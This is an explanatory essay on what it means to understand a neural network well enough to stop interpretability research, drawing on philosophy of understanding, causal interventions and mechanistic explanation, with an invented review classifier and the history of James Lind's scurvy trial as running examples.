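# What counts as understanding a neural network well enough for interpretability research to stop

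## Three things one can know about a system, and how neural networks are studied

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what trained neural networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Such networks run chatbots, translation services and image search. Engineers can copy a network, run it and measure how often it is right, but they usually cannot explain how it produces its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes decades of attempts to find an explanation. In 1986, for instance, Geoffrey Hinton showed that units inside a network could learn to represent recognisable properties of the things it had learned about.

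Some researchers want a complete account of how a network works, and others want only enough to correct or monitor it. How much is enough depends partly on what one means by understanding. Someone may know that changing one thing reliably changes another without knowing how. Philosophers call understanding why the change has that effect *explanatory understanding*. They call it *objectual understanding* when a person understands a whole subject, including how the explanations of its various behaviours fit together. *Understanding in Medicine* (Varga, 2023) uses both terms to ask what it takes to understand a disease, and they can be applied to networks without much difficulty.

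### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The input, such as a sentence or a photograph, becomes a list of numbers. Each *layer* of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. Each place in a layer where a result appears is a *unit*, or neuron, and its value for a particular input is its *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

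The rest of this discussion uses an invented example, a small network that labels reviews positive or negative. Its input is a count of how often each of 5,000 words and punctuation marks occurs in the review. It has one middle layer of four units. Each unit multiplies the 5,000 counts by its own 5,000 weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final step multiplies these four outputs, called activations, by four more weights and adds the products and a last constant to give a score. The label is positive if the score is above zero. The network has 20,009 weights and constants in total.

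A training procedure set those numbers. The programmer chose that procedure and the number of layers and units. The procedure runs the network on thousands of labelled reviews and repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This leaves the programmer with a network that labels reviews well but no record of what any of its 20,009 numbers is for, and a large language model has billions of such numbers.

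Good test results do not show how a network computes its outputs. Two networks can produce identical outputs in different ways, one using properties that remain reliable on new data and the other using a shortcut. For example, a network that learned to classify reviews by counting exclamation marks might do fairly well on film reviews but fail on complaints about an airline.

Today's chatbots run on a design called the *transformer*, and one property of it makes the researchers' work easier. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, instead of overwriting it. If h₀ is the list at the start, then after ℓ layers the list is

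h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where the attention parts (Attn) mostly move information between positions in the text and the parts written MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, transform it at each position. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component contributed to it.

### What researchers do to a network

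Neuroscientists can observe and change only a little of what goes on in a living brain, but anyone with access to an artificial network can read every activation and replace it with another value.

The simplest method is to record activations and see which inputs strongly activate a given unit. This has limited success because many units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more things than it has units by giving each one a direction across many units, with the directions overlapping slightly. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation that stand for something, such as a topic or a property of the input. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to find features by rewriting each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers have extracted millions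 of features from large models this way, and many are far easier to recognise than single units. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that many extracted features may have no causal role in what the model does.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

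To find that out, researchers intervene on the network. In *ablation*, they switch off a component or replace its activation with another value, and see what changes. In *steering*, they push the behaviour one way by adding a direction, called a *steering vector*, to the activations or subtracting it from them. The results help them trace a *circuit*, a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that still performs a task across a collection of examples. Others follow the flow of features behind one answer to a single prompt.

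These methods support claims of very different strength, and researchers do not always distinguish between them. Barez and colleagues argue that changing a behaviour through an intervention is much weaker evidence than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it.

### Knowing that an intervention works

Suppose a researcher runs the review network on 500 positive reviews from a film site, setting the third unit to zero each time, and finds that the label turns negative in every case. She has learned something about cause and effect, and the philosopher James Woodward has given an influential account of this kind of knowledge.

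His account builds on an old idea, close to common sense, that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a means of changing E. The difficulty is saying which ways of changing C are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle's position is correlated with storms, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. If an experimenter checked the air pressure and set the needle to match, the needle would still be correlated with storms, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it causes them. A drug trial can mislead in a different way. If being given a pill makes patients feel better, they will recover after taking it even when the drug in it is useless.

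Woodward's remedy is to define an ideal *intervention*, a change to X so clean that if Y then changes, it can only have changed through X. He sets four conditions:

1. The intervention alone fixes the value of X, overriding whatever normally sets it.
2. It has no effect on Y by a route that bypasses X, as the comfort of taking a pill does.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
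4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

So X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances at hand. Critics object that this is circular because the conditions for an intervention are themselves stated in terms of causes. Woodward replies that those conditions involve causal relations other than the one between X and Y. An experimenter can check that nothing else interferes without already knowing whether X causes Y, and if that were impossible, nobody could learn anything from an experiment.

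Switching off the third unit comes close to the ideal. A line of code overwrites its activation regardless of what the review contains, without directly changing any other unit or the text. The third condition would fail if the researcher chose which reviews to run with the unit off by counting their complaints, because complaints also affect the label independently of the unit. She can avoid this problem by running every review twice, once with the unit on and once with it off.

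The fourth unit of the same network shows why she needs to intervene. Suppose it responds to exclamation marks, which enthusiastic reviewers use a lot. Its activation then predicts the label fairly well, and a probe trained on it would do well. But its outgoing weight is zero, so changing its activation doesn't change the network's output, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the probability of a positive label when the unit is *observed* at some value, P(Y | X = x), differs from the overall probability, P(Y), but the probability when someone *sets* the unit to that value, P(Y | do(X = x)), is the same as P(Y).

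After 500 trials, the researcher knows which unit to switch off to get a negative label, and she can predict that doing so will flip the label of the next positive review from the film site. Such knowledge can be very useful. Sailors, for example, knew that lemons prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. But she doesn't know why the label flips, or whether it would also flip for a restaurant review or a review half as enthusiastic.

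### Explanatory understanding

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher who works on the theory of knowledge, uses an example to show what she lacks. A house burns down because of faulty wiring. A young boy hears this from a reliable source and believes it, so he knows the cause of the fire, but he has no idea how faulty wiring might start one. Varga considers the boy's deficit practical as well as intellectual, because the boy cannot reach correct conclusions about similar cases in slightly different circumstances. For instance, he could not say whether the house would have been safe with the electricity switched off at the mains.

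Grimm's *Understanding* gives a more everyday example. A woman's knee knocks a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who understands why it spilled can say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, and whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Someone who has only been told that the knock caused the spill may not be able to answer these questions.

The researcher is better placed than the boy, having done the experiment herself, but she too has a cause without a connection. So she looks at the weights. The third unit turns out to have a weight of 1 for each of some sixty words of praise ("superb", "delightful"), a weight of −2 for "not", "never" and "hardly", and zero for everything else. The final step multiplies its activation by 2. The final constant is −1. For a review of the kind she tested, with no complaints in it,

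score = 2 × (activation of the third unit) − 1

The review "Superb, a delightful film" contains two words of praise, so the unit has a value of 2 and the score is 3. With the unit off, the score is −1 and the label is negative.

She can now say what would have happened otherwise. With one word of praise, the score would have been 1 and the label still positive. "Not superb" would have brought the unit to zero and made the label negative without any ablation. Had training left the final constant at +1, switching off the unit would not have flipped the label. The network outputs negative whenever nothing pushes the score above zero, as with "The film lasts two hours", so the flip does not mean that the network detected something negative in the review.

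Philosophers call what the researcher has acquired and the boy has not *grasping*, and many treat it as an ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a car mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills breaks the ability into six, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists. A person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also reason from cause to effect and from effect to cause, both in the original case and in one that differs somewhat.

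A person can know the right explanation without grasping it. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) describes a physics student who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. The explanation requires the push of the apparently passive slope against the block, a force that beginners find baffling. The student has learned by rote to draw an arrow for this force, draws it correctly in every question about slopes, and believes the explanation on good authority, so by ordinary standards he knows it. But he doesn't grasp what the force is or why he is drawing it, and this becomes apparent when a problem looks unfamiliar. Strevens proposes that grasping a property consists in being able to recognise instances of it.

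Some philosophers doubt that grasping is anything special. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial", since scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge also requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, one must be able to notice when it is not. Christoph Kelp imagines an omniscient being that never draws an inference or makes a prediction, and asks whether anyone would deny that it understands. These objections bear on what grasping is, but they weaken the usual way of testing for it much less, because Kelp's being would answer every what-if question correctly if asked.

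A feeling of insight is a much worse test. The philosopher Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can end someone's puzzlement as well as a good one can. Henk de Regt later distinguished feeling that one understands from actually understanding, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. The feeling may still carry some information, as Peter Lipton has argued, but it needs checking against something else.

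This risk exists in interpretability, where researchers commonly interpret a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most. For the third unit, these would be glowing reviews, and a researcher would readily conclude that it is "the positivity unit" and find that satisfying, even if they had the default label wrong. Barez and colleagues complain that the field often validates its methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.

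### Objectual understanding

People also speak of understanding a thing, such as the subway, Congress or hydrodynamics. In another example adapted from Grimm, Paul knows the history of the New York subway and all of its routes. If he has no idea how its parts depend on one another, it would still be fair to say that he does not understand the subway, and more facts of the same sort would not change that.

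The same goes for the review network. A researcher could fill a notebook with true statements about it: the weight on "dreadful" in the first unit, the highest activation of the second unit on record, the share of training reviews that were negative. Each entry could be correct, and the notebook as a whole might still give no answer when someone asks what the network will do with a review that praises the acting and pans the script. That takes the relations between the entries. In this case they fit on one line:

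score = 2 × praise + 3 × rating − 2 × complaint − 1

Complaint is the activation of the first unit, which counts words like "dreadful" and "dull". Rating is the activation of the second unit, which counts expressions like "five-star", and Praise is the activation of the third. The unit for exclamation marks is left out.

From this the researcher can tell where her earlier finding stops holding. The film site she used does not give star ratings. On a site that does, a review might read "Superb, five-star" and score 4. Switching off the third unit lowers the score to 2, but the label stays positive unless she switches off the second unit as well. Her explanation of the first 500 cases was correct but did not let her predict this, because nothing else was raising the score in those reviews. Something similar happens in large networks, where other components sometimes compensate for one that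 researchers have ablated. Barez and colleagues cite this *hydra effect* among the reasons why finding the right component does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

She can also predict mistakes nobody has seen yet. The network will classify "Never a dull moment" as negative, since "never" counts against praise and "dull" as a complaint. She can sort the network's errors into kinds, such as negated complaints and reviews with no opinion, and decide which to investigate next. Varga regards this last ability as a mark of objectual understanding, because someone with that understanding should have a good idea of which further explanations are worth seeking.

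Objectual understanding comes in degrees, and how much is enough to count as understanding depends on context. Grimm, in *Understanding and Transparency*, suggests that someone with an accurate picture of 40 per cent of a subject might pass as understanding it at a cocktail party but not in an exam. *Explicating objectual understanding* likewise makes the threshold depend on context. Objectual understanding is also compatible with some error, at least according to Jonathan Kvanvig, who allows false beliefs about peripheral matters but not central ones. On his view, the researcher could misremember the weight on "hardly" and still understand her network, but not if she wrongly believed that the default label was positive.

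### Whether the difference is one of kind

Philosophers disagree about whether objectual understanding is anything more than a large stock of explanatory understanding. Grimm thinks the difference is one of degree, since both involve grasping what depends on what. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled has a sort of mental map with a single arrow, from the knock to the spill. Someone who understands the US House of Representatives has a map with many arrows, showing how bills become laws, how committees form and who may speak when. Khalifa also argues that objectual understanding reduces to explanatory understanding. His reasoning is roughly that a subject matter is made up of states of affairs, so a person who can explain enough of them has nothing left to understand.

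Kvanvig replies that in some systems things happen by chance. There may be no explanation of why one outcome occurred rather than another, but a person can still grasp the probabilities and so understand the system to some extent. This reply does not apply to the review network, where every label follows from the text and 20,009 numbers. Classification supports his position better. Varga observes that sorting a disease into its forms improves our understanding of it without explaining anything, and *Explicating objectual understanding* allows that people understand some subjects through purely classificatory theories. The researcher's sorted list of errors is a small example. A defender of the reduction could answer that the list is useful only because it shows the researcher which explanations to look for.

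Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, holds that neither kind of understanding reduces to the other. Part of the disagreement, though, seems to be about how to classify the same knowledge. Suppose one researcher can explain what the third unit does with praise and a colleague can explain what the second does with ratings. Even with both explanations, they can't predict the label of a review that contains praise and a rating until someone works out how the two effects combine. Kvanvig's allies can describe knowing how they combine as something a collection of explanations lacks, while Grimm can describe it as grasping one more dependency.

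Varga leaves the question open but keeps the distinction, borrowing Michael Stuart's practical argument that even if one kind reduces to the other, people reach them by different routes and have different ways of telling when they have succeeded. This is clearly true of networks. One can check whether a researcher can explain a behaviour by changing something about it and asking her to predict the result. Checking whether she understands the network requires drawing inputs without regard to anything she has already explained, and seeing whether she knows which of her explanations apply.

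## When an inquiry may stop

Once the researcher has explained why switching off the third unit turns a film review negative, she can answer her original question and predict new cases. Whether she may stop depends on the scope of the inquiry. She may have finished with that behaviour while knowing little about the rest of the network, and even if she understood the whole network, she would still not understand a chatbot.

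### A behaviour, a model and a field

Interpretability work can end on three scales. A researcher can stop investigating one behaviour, such as the flipped label. A team can stop investigating one model, such as the review network. The whole field could stop if its members and funders decided that nobody needed to do this research any more.

A reason to stop studying one model may not be a reason to stop interpretability research as a whole. If somebody fully explains the review network, work on that model is over, but developers keep training new ones. If the company that owns the network replaces it, hardly anyone has reason to keep studying it, whether or not anyone has explained it. A funder might decide that interpretability as a whole does less good than ordinary testing and cancel its grants, even with behaviours still unexplained.

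*Closing* an inquiry means ending it legitimately because the people conducting it have reached its goal. A funder who cancels the grants may be acting sensibly, but is abandoning the inquiry rather than closing it. Some rules philosophers have proposed are about closing an inquiry, while others are only about when to stop working on it.

### Stopping at objectual understanding

Varga holds that objectual understanding satisfies the desire to comprehend a subject, and that attaining it "legitimately closes the investigation into the subject". He credits the philosophers Kvanvig, J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon with the view that objectual understanding is the goal of inquiry.

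In *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding* (2013), Kvanvig argues that curiosity drives ordinary thinking, so whatever people seek when they are curious has value because of its role in that thinking. He thinks they typically seek objectual understanding. His main opponents hold that knowledge is enough to satisfy curiosity.

An example in Pritchard's *Understanding and veritism* (2024) counts against those opponents. Suppose a recognised expert tells you the answer to your question. You know it is correct, but it makes no sense to you. Pritchard thinks you should continue inquiring until you understand it. That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Kvanvig's. The researcher who asked why the label flips needs to understand why it flips, but the example doesn't show that she must also understand the other units.

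Some inquiries clearly end without objectual understanding. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, describe a woman who works out that her tumble dryer has stopped because someone unplugged it. She understands why it stopped and doesn't need to study electricity or the engineering of tumble dryers. They use the example to argue that understanding why something happened is not always much of an achievement. They attach special value to *rich* objectual understanding, which covers a wide subject and lets a person answer many what-if questions and easily fit in new information. But they leave open in what sense such understanding is the goal of inquiry, so Varga credits them with more than that paper argues.

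The closure claim is therefore more plausible for a whole model than for a single behaviour. Varga seems to have something similar in mind, since he describes systematic understanding of a disease as a goal of medicine that is too large for a single inquiry.

Even for a model, the claim needs a threshold, because objectual understanding can always be deeper or richer. Researchers could never close an inquiry if that required the deepest possible understanding, and they could close it almost immediately if any amount were enough. Carter and Gordon contrast a novice fire officer, who notices faulty wiring and rightly concludes that it burned the house down, with a scientist who has studied the wiring, the spectrum of the flames and the chemistry of the site. Both understand why the house burned down. The novice's understanding might satisfy an insurer who suspects arson, but it would not help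 an engineer who wants to design safer wiring.

Satisfied curiosity is not enough to justify ending an inquiry. Kvanvig concedes that people can satisfy their curiosity with an account that only seems to make sense of things. Grimm objects, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this threatens to make apparent understanding a legitimate place to stop. A researcher whose curiosity was satisfied by the label "the positivity unit" could then stop, even if the label only seemed to explain the unit.

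### Knowing enough for the task

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, proposes a threshold for understanding that varies. He holds that the best possible understanding of something is complete and perfectly connected knowledge of it, and that people understand it better the closer they come to this ideal. To show why the connections matter, he imagines a man who knows that a substance turned blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the substance is an acid, and that the paper turned red for that reason. The man heard each fact from a different person in a different language and has not yet put them together, so he understands very little.

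On Kelp's account, we can say outright that someone understands a thing if they are close enough to the ideal to be likely to succeed at any task the context sets, provided they also have the required skills. Because of the condition about skills, a dyslexic student who knows the material but cannot show it in an exam can still count as understanding it. Kelp uses an example from Daniel Wilkenfeld to show how the context matters. Primary school teachers discussing exam results may truthfully say that a person understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee hiring a geography professor would have to deny it of the same person, with the same knowledge.

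This gives the researcher a definite place to stop. If her task is to predict what switching off the third unit does to reviews on the film site, she knows enough. If the site later introduces star ratings, she no longer knows enough and has to resume her inquiry, although she was right to stop when she did.

Kelp wants to say when sentences such as "she understands it" are true, and for that purpose the context can be whatever the speakers have in mind. Used as a rule for stopping, this gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the task. A company in a hurry to release a model could set its staff easy questions about it, and they could truthfully tell one another that they understood it, while a regulator with harder questions could truthfully deny it on the same day. The company and the regulator would have to settle which questions should count on other grounds, such as the harm a wrong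 answer could do. If customers will use the model in ways nobody has foreseen, nobody can list all the tasks in advance.

Kelp also describes how understanding can improve while the explanation stays the same. A student learns the correct explanation of how objects accelerate under gravity. Later she hears Aristotle's explanation, on which acceleration depends on mass, and cannot tell which to accept. Then she learns of Galileo's thought experiment, which shows that Aristotle's view contradicts itself when a light object is tied to a heavy one. She can now reject Aristotle's explanation, and Kelp thinks she understands the acceleration better than she did at the start. Similarly, a researcher with the right explanation of a circuit may still have work to do if another explanation fits all the same tests.

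### Where a mechanistic explanation ends

Much of biology explains a phenomenon by describing a *mechanism*, a set of parts whose organised activities produce it. Each part has parts of its own, so a biologist could always explain further. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) examines where biologists stop. One of its examples is how sodium gets into a nerve cell. A change in voltage repels a positively charged section of a protein in the cell's membrane. The section rotates, a pore opens, and sodium ions move through it. Neurobiologists could go on to ask about the quantum physics of the protein's chemical bonds, but they rarely do.

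Machamer, Darden and Craver say that an explanation *bottoms out* when it reaches parts and activities that a scientist, a research group or a field accepts as fundamental, or at least as unproblematic for its purposes. Neurobiologists who study behaviour stop at a higher level than those who study molecules. The stopping point can also change over time. Seventeenth-century scientists explained things by pushing, fitting and colliding, but later scientists also needed chemical and electrical activities.

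Researchers can see the lowest level of an artificial network from the start. The review network multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, and no one studying it needs to know how a chip does arithmetic. But if reaching the lowest level were enough, researchers could stop as soon as they had the weights. They still lack a good description at some level between the single weight and the whole behaviour. Features are the obvious candidates, but researchers still dispute whether the ones they extract play a causal role, so the field can hardly treat them as unproblematic. Reaching the lowest level also doesn't settle how much of the network an explanation must cover. For example, the researcher's account of the third unit goes down to the weights but leaves out the ratings.

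Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, argue that if mechanistic explanations are to be objective, the stopping point should not depend only on taste or interest. They propose judging completeness against a contrastive question, of the form "Why this rather than that?" Suppose a biologist wants to know why the electrical pulse in a certain neuron peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. She identifies the mechanism that produces the actual pulse and the possible mechanisms that would produce a higher one. She then compares the actual mechanism with the most similar of these alternatives. The complete answer to her question is the list of differences between those two that all the other alternatives share.

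The same procedure explains why the review network classifies "Superb, a delightful film" as positive rather than negative. Among reviews that, like this one, contain no ratings or complaints, every negative one has a praise activation below one half, and this one has an activation of 2. This explanation is complete without any of the individual word weights.

The procedure makes completeness less arbitrary, but interests still affect the choice of question and how far down to go. On how far down to go, Krickel and colleagues draw on earlier work by Kohár and Krickel, who would stop at the points where an intervention produces the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues acknowledge that what takes the least effort may depend on which experimental tools are available.

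### Whether more detail is always better

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan are often misread as supporting as much detail as possible. They hold that an explanation of how a mechanism works must include some details of its workings, and that a complete one would include all the relevant parts, properties, activities and organisation, and nothing irrelevant. They call this *Salmon completeness*, but they don't require scientists to reach it, since that would mean nobody has ever explained anything.

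In the review network, the fourth unit is irrelevant to the labels because its outgoing weight is zero. Including it makes an account of the labels longer but no better. Leaving out the weight on "hardly" makes the account simpler, but anyone relying on that account will mispredict the label for "Hardly superb".

Leaving out detail can also make an explanation more general. Krickel and colleagues discuss why some people with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits while others do not. The proposed answer, so far based on correlations, is that people with deficits have worse damage in the brain regions that normally have the most connections. Each brain is wired differently, and listing every connection in every patient would add nothing relevant. Boone and Piccinini likewise argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete explanation need not be as detailed as possible.

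Lindley Darden distinguishes an abstract explanation, which she calls a *schema*, from an incomplete one, which she calls a *sketch*. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is a schema, since a biologist can fill in the particular sequences and the steps between them. A sketch uses words such as "activate" or "cause" to stand in for something nobody has found yet. "This unit represents sentiment" is a schema if whoever wrote it can explain how the unit comes to respond as it does and what the later layers do with the result, and a sketch if not.

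One way to find gaps in an explanation is to turn it into a program and run it. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that simulations with mathematical models can help show that a mechanistic explanation is complete. For the review network, a researcher could write a short program that used only her explanation and compare its labels with the network's. A program based on the third unit alone would match the network on film reviews that contain no complaints, but not on reviews from a site with star ratings.

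Passing such a test doesn't settle whether more detail is worth having. According to the encyclopedia, whether a model is "complete enough" is a practical matter that depends on what people want it for. At least some of the entry's contributors also suspect that much research continues because scientists have new instruments and want to use them, and that it produces ever finer data about things that often don't matter. One could easily extend this suspicion to any field with powerful tools and unlimited access to its subject.

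### When research costs more than it is worth

Another approach is to ask what further research would change. Suppose a hotel company wants to save £10,000 by using the review network to sort guests' reviews, so that staff read only the negative ones. The researcher has explained the third unit but has not looked at the others, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the network has a flaw that would annoy customers and cost the company £30,000. For £5,000 she could examine the rest of the network and find out for certain.

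If the company goes ahead without the research, it can expect to gain

0.9 × £10,000 − 0.1 × £30,000 = £6,000

If the company pays for the research, it will use the network only if there is no flaw, and can expect to make 0.9 × £10,000 = £9,000 before paying the researcher. That is £3,000 more than it can expect without the research, but the research costs £5,000, so the company should not pay for it.

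Now suppose the possible flaw is that the network hides safety warnings, which would cost the company £20 million, and the researcher puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. Without research, using the network would lose the company about £10,000 on average, so the company should not use it and would gain nothing. With research, it can expect to gain £9,990. The research is worth nearly twice what it costs, even though this flaw is a hundred times less likely than the first one.

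In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw, *L* the loss it would cause and *G* the gain from a network without it, the company should pay no more than the smaller of *p* × *L* and (1 − *p*) × *G* for research that settles whether the flaw exists.

| Chance of a flaw | Loss | Best choice without research | Most that research is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £30,000 | Use the network | £3,000 |
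| 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | Don't use it | £9,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £20 million | Use the network | £2,000 |

The value of research is capped here because the company can always go back to having people read the reviews. If it could not, and the research also showed how to remove the flaw, research on the 1-in-1,000 risk would be worth about £20,000 for the avoided loss alone.

These figures are for research that never misses a flaw. Suppose the researcher's methods raise no false alarms but catch only half of such flaws. In the 1-in-1,000 case, using the network after a clean result would still carry an expected loss of about £10, averaged over all the possible outcomes. The company would refuse to use the network whatever she found, so her research would be worth nothing. An unreliable explanation may therefore be no better than none when the possible loss is very large. Methods that caught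 nine flaws in ten would be worth £7,990.

The decision about research also depends on the chance of a flaw, and the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 is enough to reverse it. The researcher has to estimate that chance before she has examined the units she would need to understand to know it. In this example her estimate is badly wrong, and she could not have discovered this from her 500 film reviews. The network's full formula gives "Superb, five-star, but a dreadful smell from the boiler" a score of 2, so the network labels the review positive and no one on the staff reads it.

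In calculations of this kind, understanding has no value beyond the money it saves. If the company could find the same flaw by running the network on a few hundred hotel reviews for £500, it should do that and leave the units unexplained. The result also depends on how many companies benefit. Research that costs £5,000 and saves one hotel company £3,000 is not worthwhile for that company, but it would save ten companies with similar networks £30,000 in total if the findings applied equally to all of them. A public funder can therefore be right to pay for work that one company is right to stop.

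### Different verdicts on the same knowledge

These ways of deciding when to stop can give opposite answers about the researcher before the hotel job, when she has explained the third unit but not examined the others. Her explanation of the flipped label already reaches additions and multiplications that everyone in her field accepts, so she has no reason to take it deeper. But if her goal was objectual understanding of the network, she cannot stop, because she does not have it. By Kelp's standard, people at the film site can truthfully say that she understands the network, but people at the hotel company cannot. Weighing costs and benefits, the hotel company should pay her to continue if it fears a hidden safety warning, but not if it fears only the smaller loss.

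Some of this conflict disappears once people say what they propose to stop. A researcher may have finished explaining one part of a network in depth and hardly begun to cover the whole, or the reverse. But some conflict remains even when everyone means the same network and the same job. The hotel company should decline to pay for more research when only £30,000 is at risk, although its researcher does not understand the network well enough to predict how it will label hotel reviews. The two judgements are compatible because the company is taking a reasonable gamble on a network it does not understand. If the possible loss turns out to be much larger, the company will need to know that this was a gamble.

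## Scurvy: a cure without an explanation

Varga's main example of a disease that medicine came to understand is scurvy, which people develop after months without vitamin C. It causes exhaustion, rotting gums, spots on the skin and wounds that don't heal. Scurvy killed millions of sailors between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and shipowners assumed that half the crew on any major voyage would die of it. The British navy nearly eliminated it more than a century before anyone identified the vitamin, but later switched to a weaker remedy without realising it was weaker.

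### What sailors knew about citrus

Vasco da Gama's crew had scurvy when they bought oranges from traders on the coast of East Africa in 1498. *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases* quotes a record of the voyage, according to which all the sick had recovered six days later. In 1617 John Woodall, a surgeon with the East India Company, wrote that lemon juice was "a precious medicine and well tried" (quoted in Lloyd, *The Conquest of Scurvy*, 1963).

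Such reports gave sailors only weak evidence that citrus worked. A crew that reached port often got fresh meat, vegetables and rest along with the fruit, so it was hard to tell which had helped. Physicians blamed an imbalance of the *humours*, fluids that supposedly governed health, and treated scurvy by bleeding patients or making them vomit with salt water. In 1734 the physician Johann Bachstrom put scurvy down solely to "a total abstinence from fresh vegetable food and greens", according to the science magazine BlueSci (2010). He was right, but he had no way of knowing what the greens contained.

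### Lind's trial

In May 1747 James Lind, surgeon on the naval ship *Salisbury*, took twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". He kept them in one place on the same diet and divided them into six pairs. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, reprints Lind's account of what each pair took every day:

- a quart of cider each
- elixir of vitriol, a preparation of sulphuric acid
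- vinegar
- half a pint of sea water
- a paste of garlic, mustard and other ingredients
- two oranges and a lemon each

The fruit ran out after six days, and by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty. The other recovered better than any of the remaining patients and became their nurse.

Lind now knew that an intervention worked, on much better evidence than da Gama's crew had. Unlike them, he could also tell that not every acid would work, because the men given vinegar or vitriol had swallowed plenty of acid without recovering.

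Varga argues that the trial met Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention so long as Lind assigned the treatments at random, and describes the groups as randomly chosen. Lind's account contradicts that description, since he gave sea water to two of the worst patients. The trial therefore didn't test sea water fairly, but that can't explain why the two men on fruit did so much better than the eight who got neither fruit nor sea water. Lind also left nobody untreated, presumably because he already knew how untreated scurvy progressed, as *‘A Defence of Physick’* suggests.

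Hughes points out that Lind was also lucky. Lind seems to have picked his six treatments from those that ships' surgeons already favoured. If he had picked six from a popular manual by the preacher John Wesley, which recommended nettle juice and cresses as well as citrus, all twelve men would almost certainly have recovered, and he would have learned little.

Lind also wanted to explain his result. According to Varga, he thought health depended on sweating, damp air blocked the pores, and lemons dissolved the blockage. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that he saw scurvy as a disease of faulty digestion. On either reading, he did not attribute scurvy to something missing from sailors' food, so he lacked explanatory understanding of his own cure. He had not even established that going without fruit caused scurvy, because his results were compatible with damp air causing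 the disease and lemons merely relieving it.

De Vreese (2008), in *Causal (mis)understanding and the search for scientific explanations*, compares Lind's explanation of scurvy with Bachstrom's. Bachstrom's was correct, but by the standards of the time Lind's seemed to offer deeper understanding, because it covered both how the disease developed and how fresh food cured it. De Vreese concludes that searching for mechanisms can be very misleading as well as enlightening.

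### Stability and specificity

Varga identifies two other gaps in what Lind knew, using Woodward's terms *stability* and *specificity*. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when other conditions change. The third unit's effect on the label in the review network is not very stable, because star ratings can cancel it. A relationship is specific if someone can finely control the effect by adjusting the cause. A volume knob gives specific control over a radio's sound, while the power switch only turns the sound on or off.

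Lind had tested fresh fruit at one dose on one ship. He did not know whether the cure would still work if sailors stored or prepared the fruit differently, which is a question about stability. He also did not know how much fruit a sailor needed, or whether half that amount would be half as effective, which are questions about specificity.

The first gap soon mattered, because fresh fruit rots on a long voyage. Lind recommended heating the juice in a bowl over nearly boiling water for several hours, until it was as thick as syrup. He believed this extract would keep for years. Hughes followed his instructions with 25 oranges and measured the vitamin C. Since 5 to 10 milligrams a day is probably enough to prevent scurvy, we can use these measurements to estimate roughly how long each batch would have protected a sailor.

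| Juice of 25 oranges | Vitamin C | Days of protection at 10 mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 384 mg | 38 |
| Extract, newly made | 192 mg | 19 |
| Extract after 7 days | 176 mg | 18 |
| Extract after 14 days | 144 mg | 14 |
| Extract after 28 days | 50 mg | 5 |

These amounts follow from the volumes and concentrations that Hughes reports. The paper's own totals are ten times larger, apparently because of a unit error.

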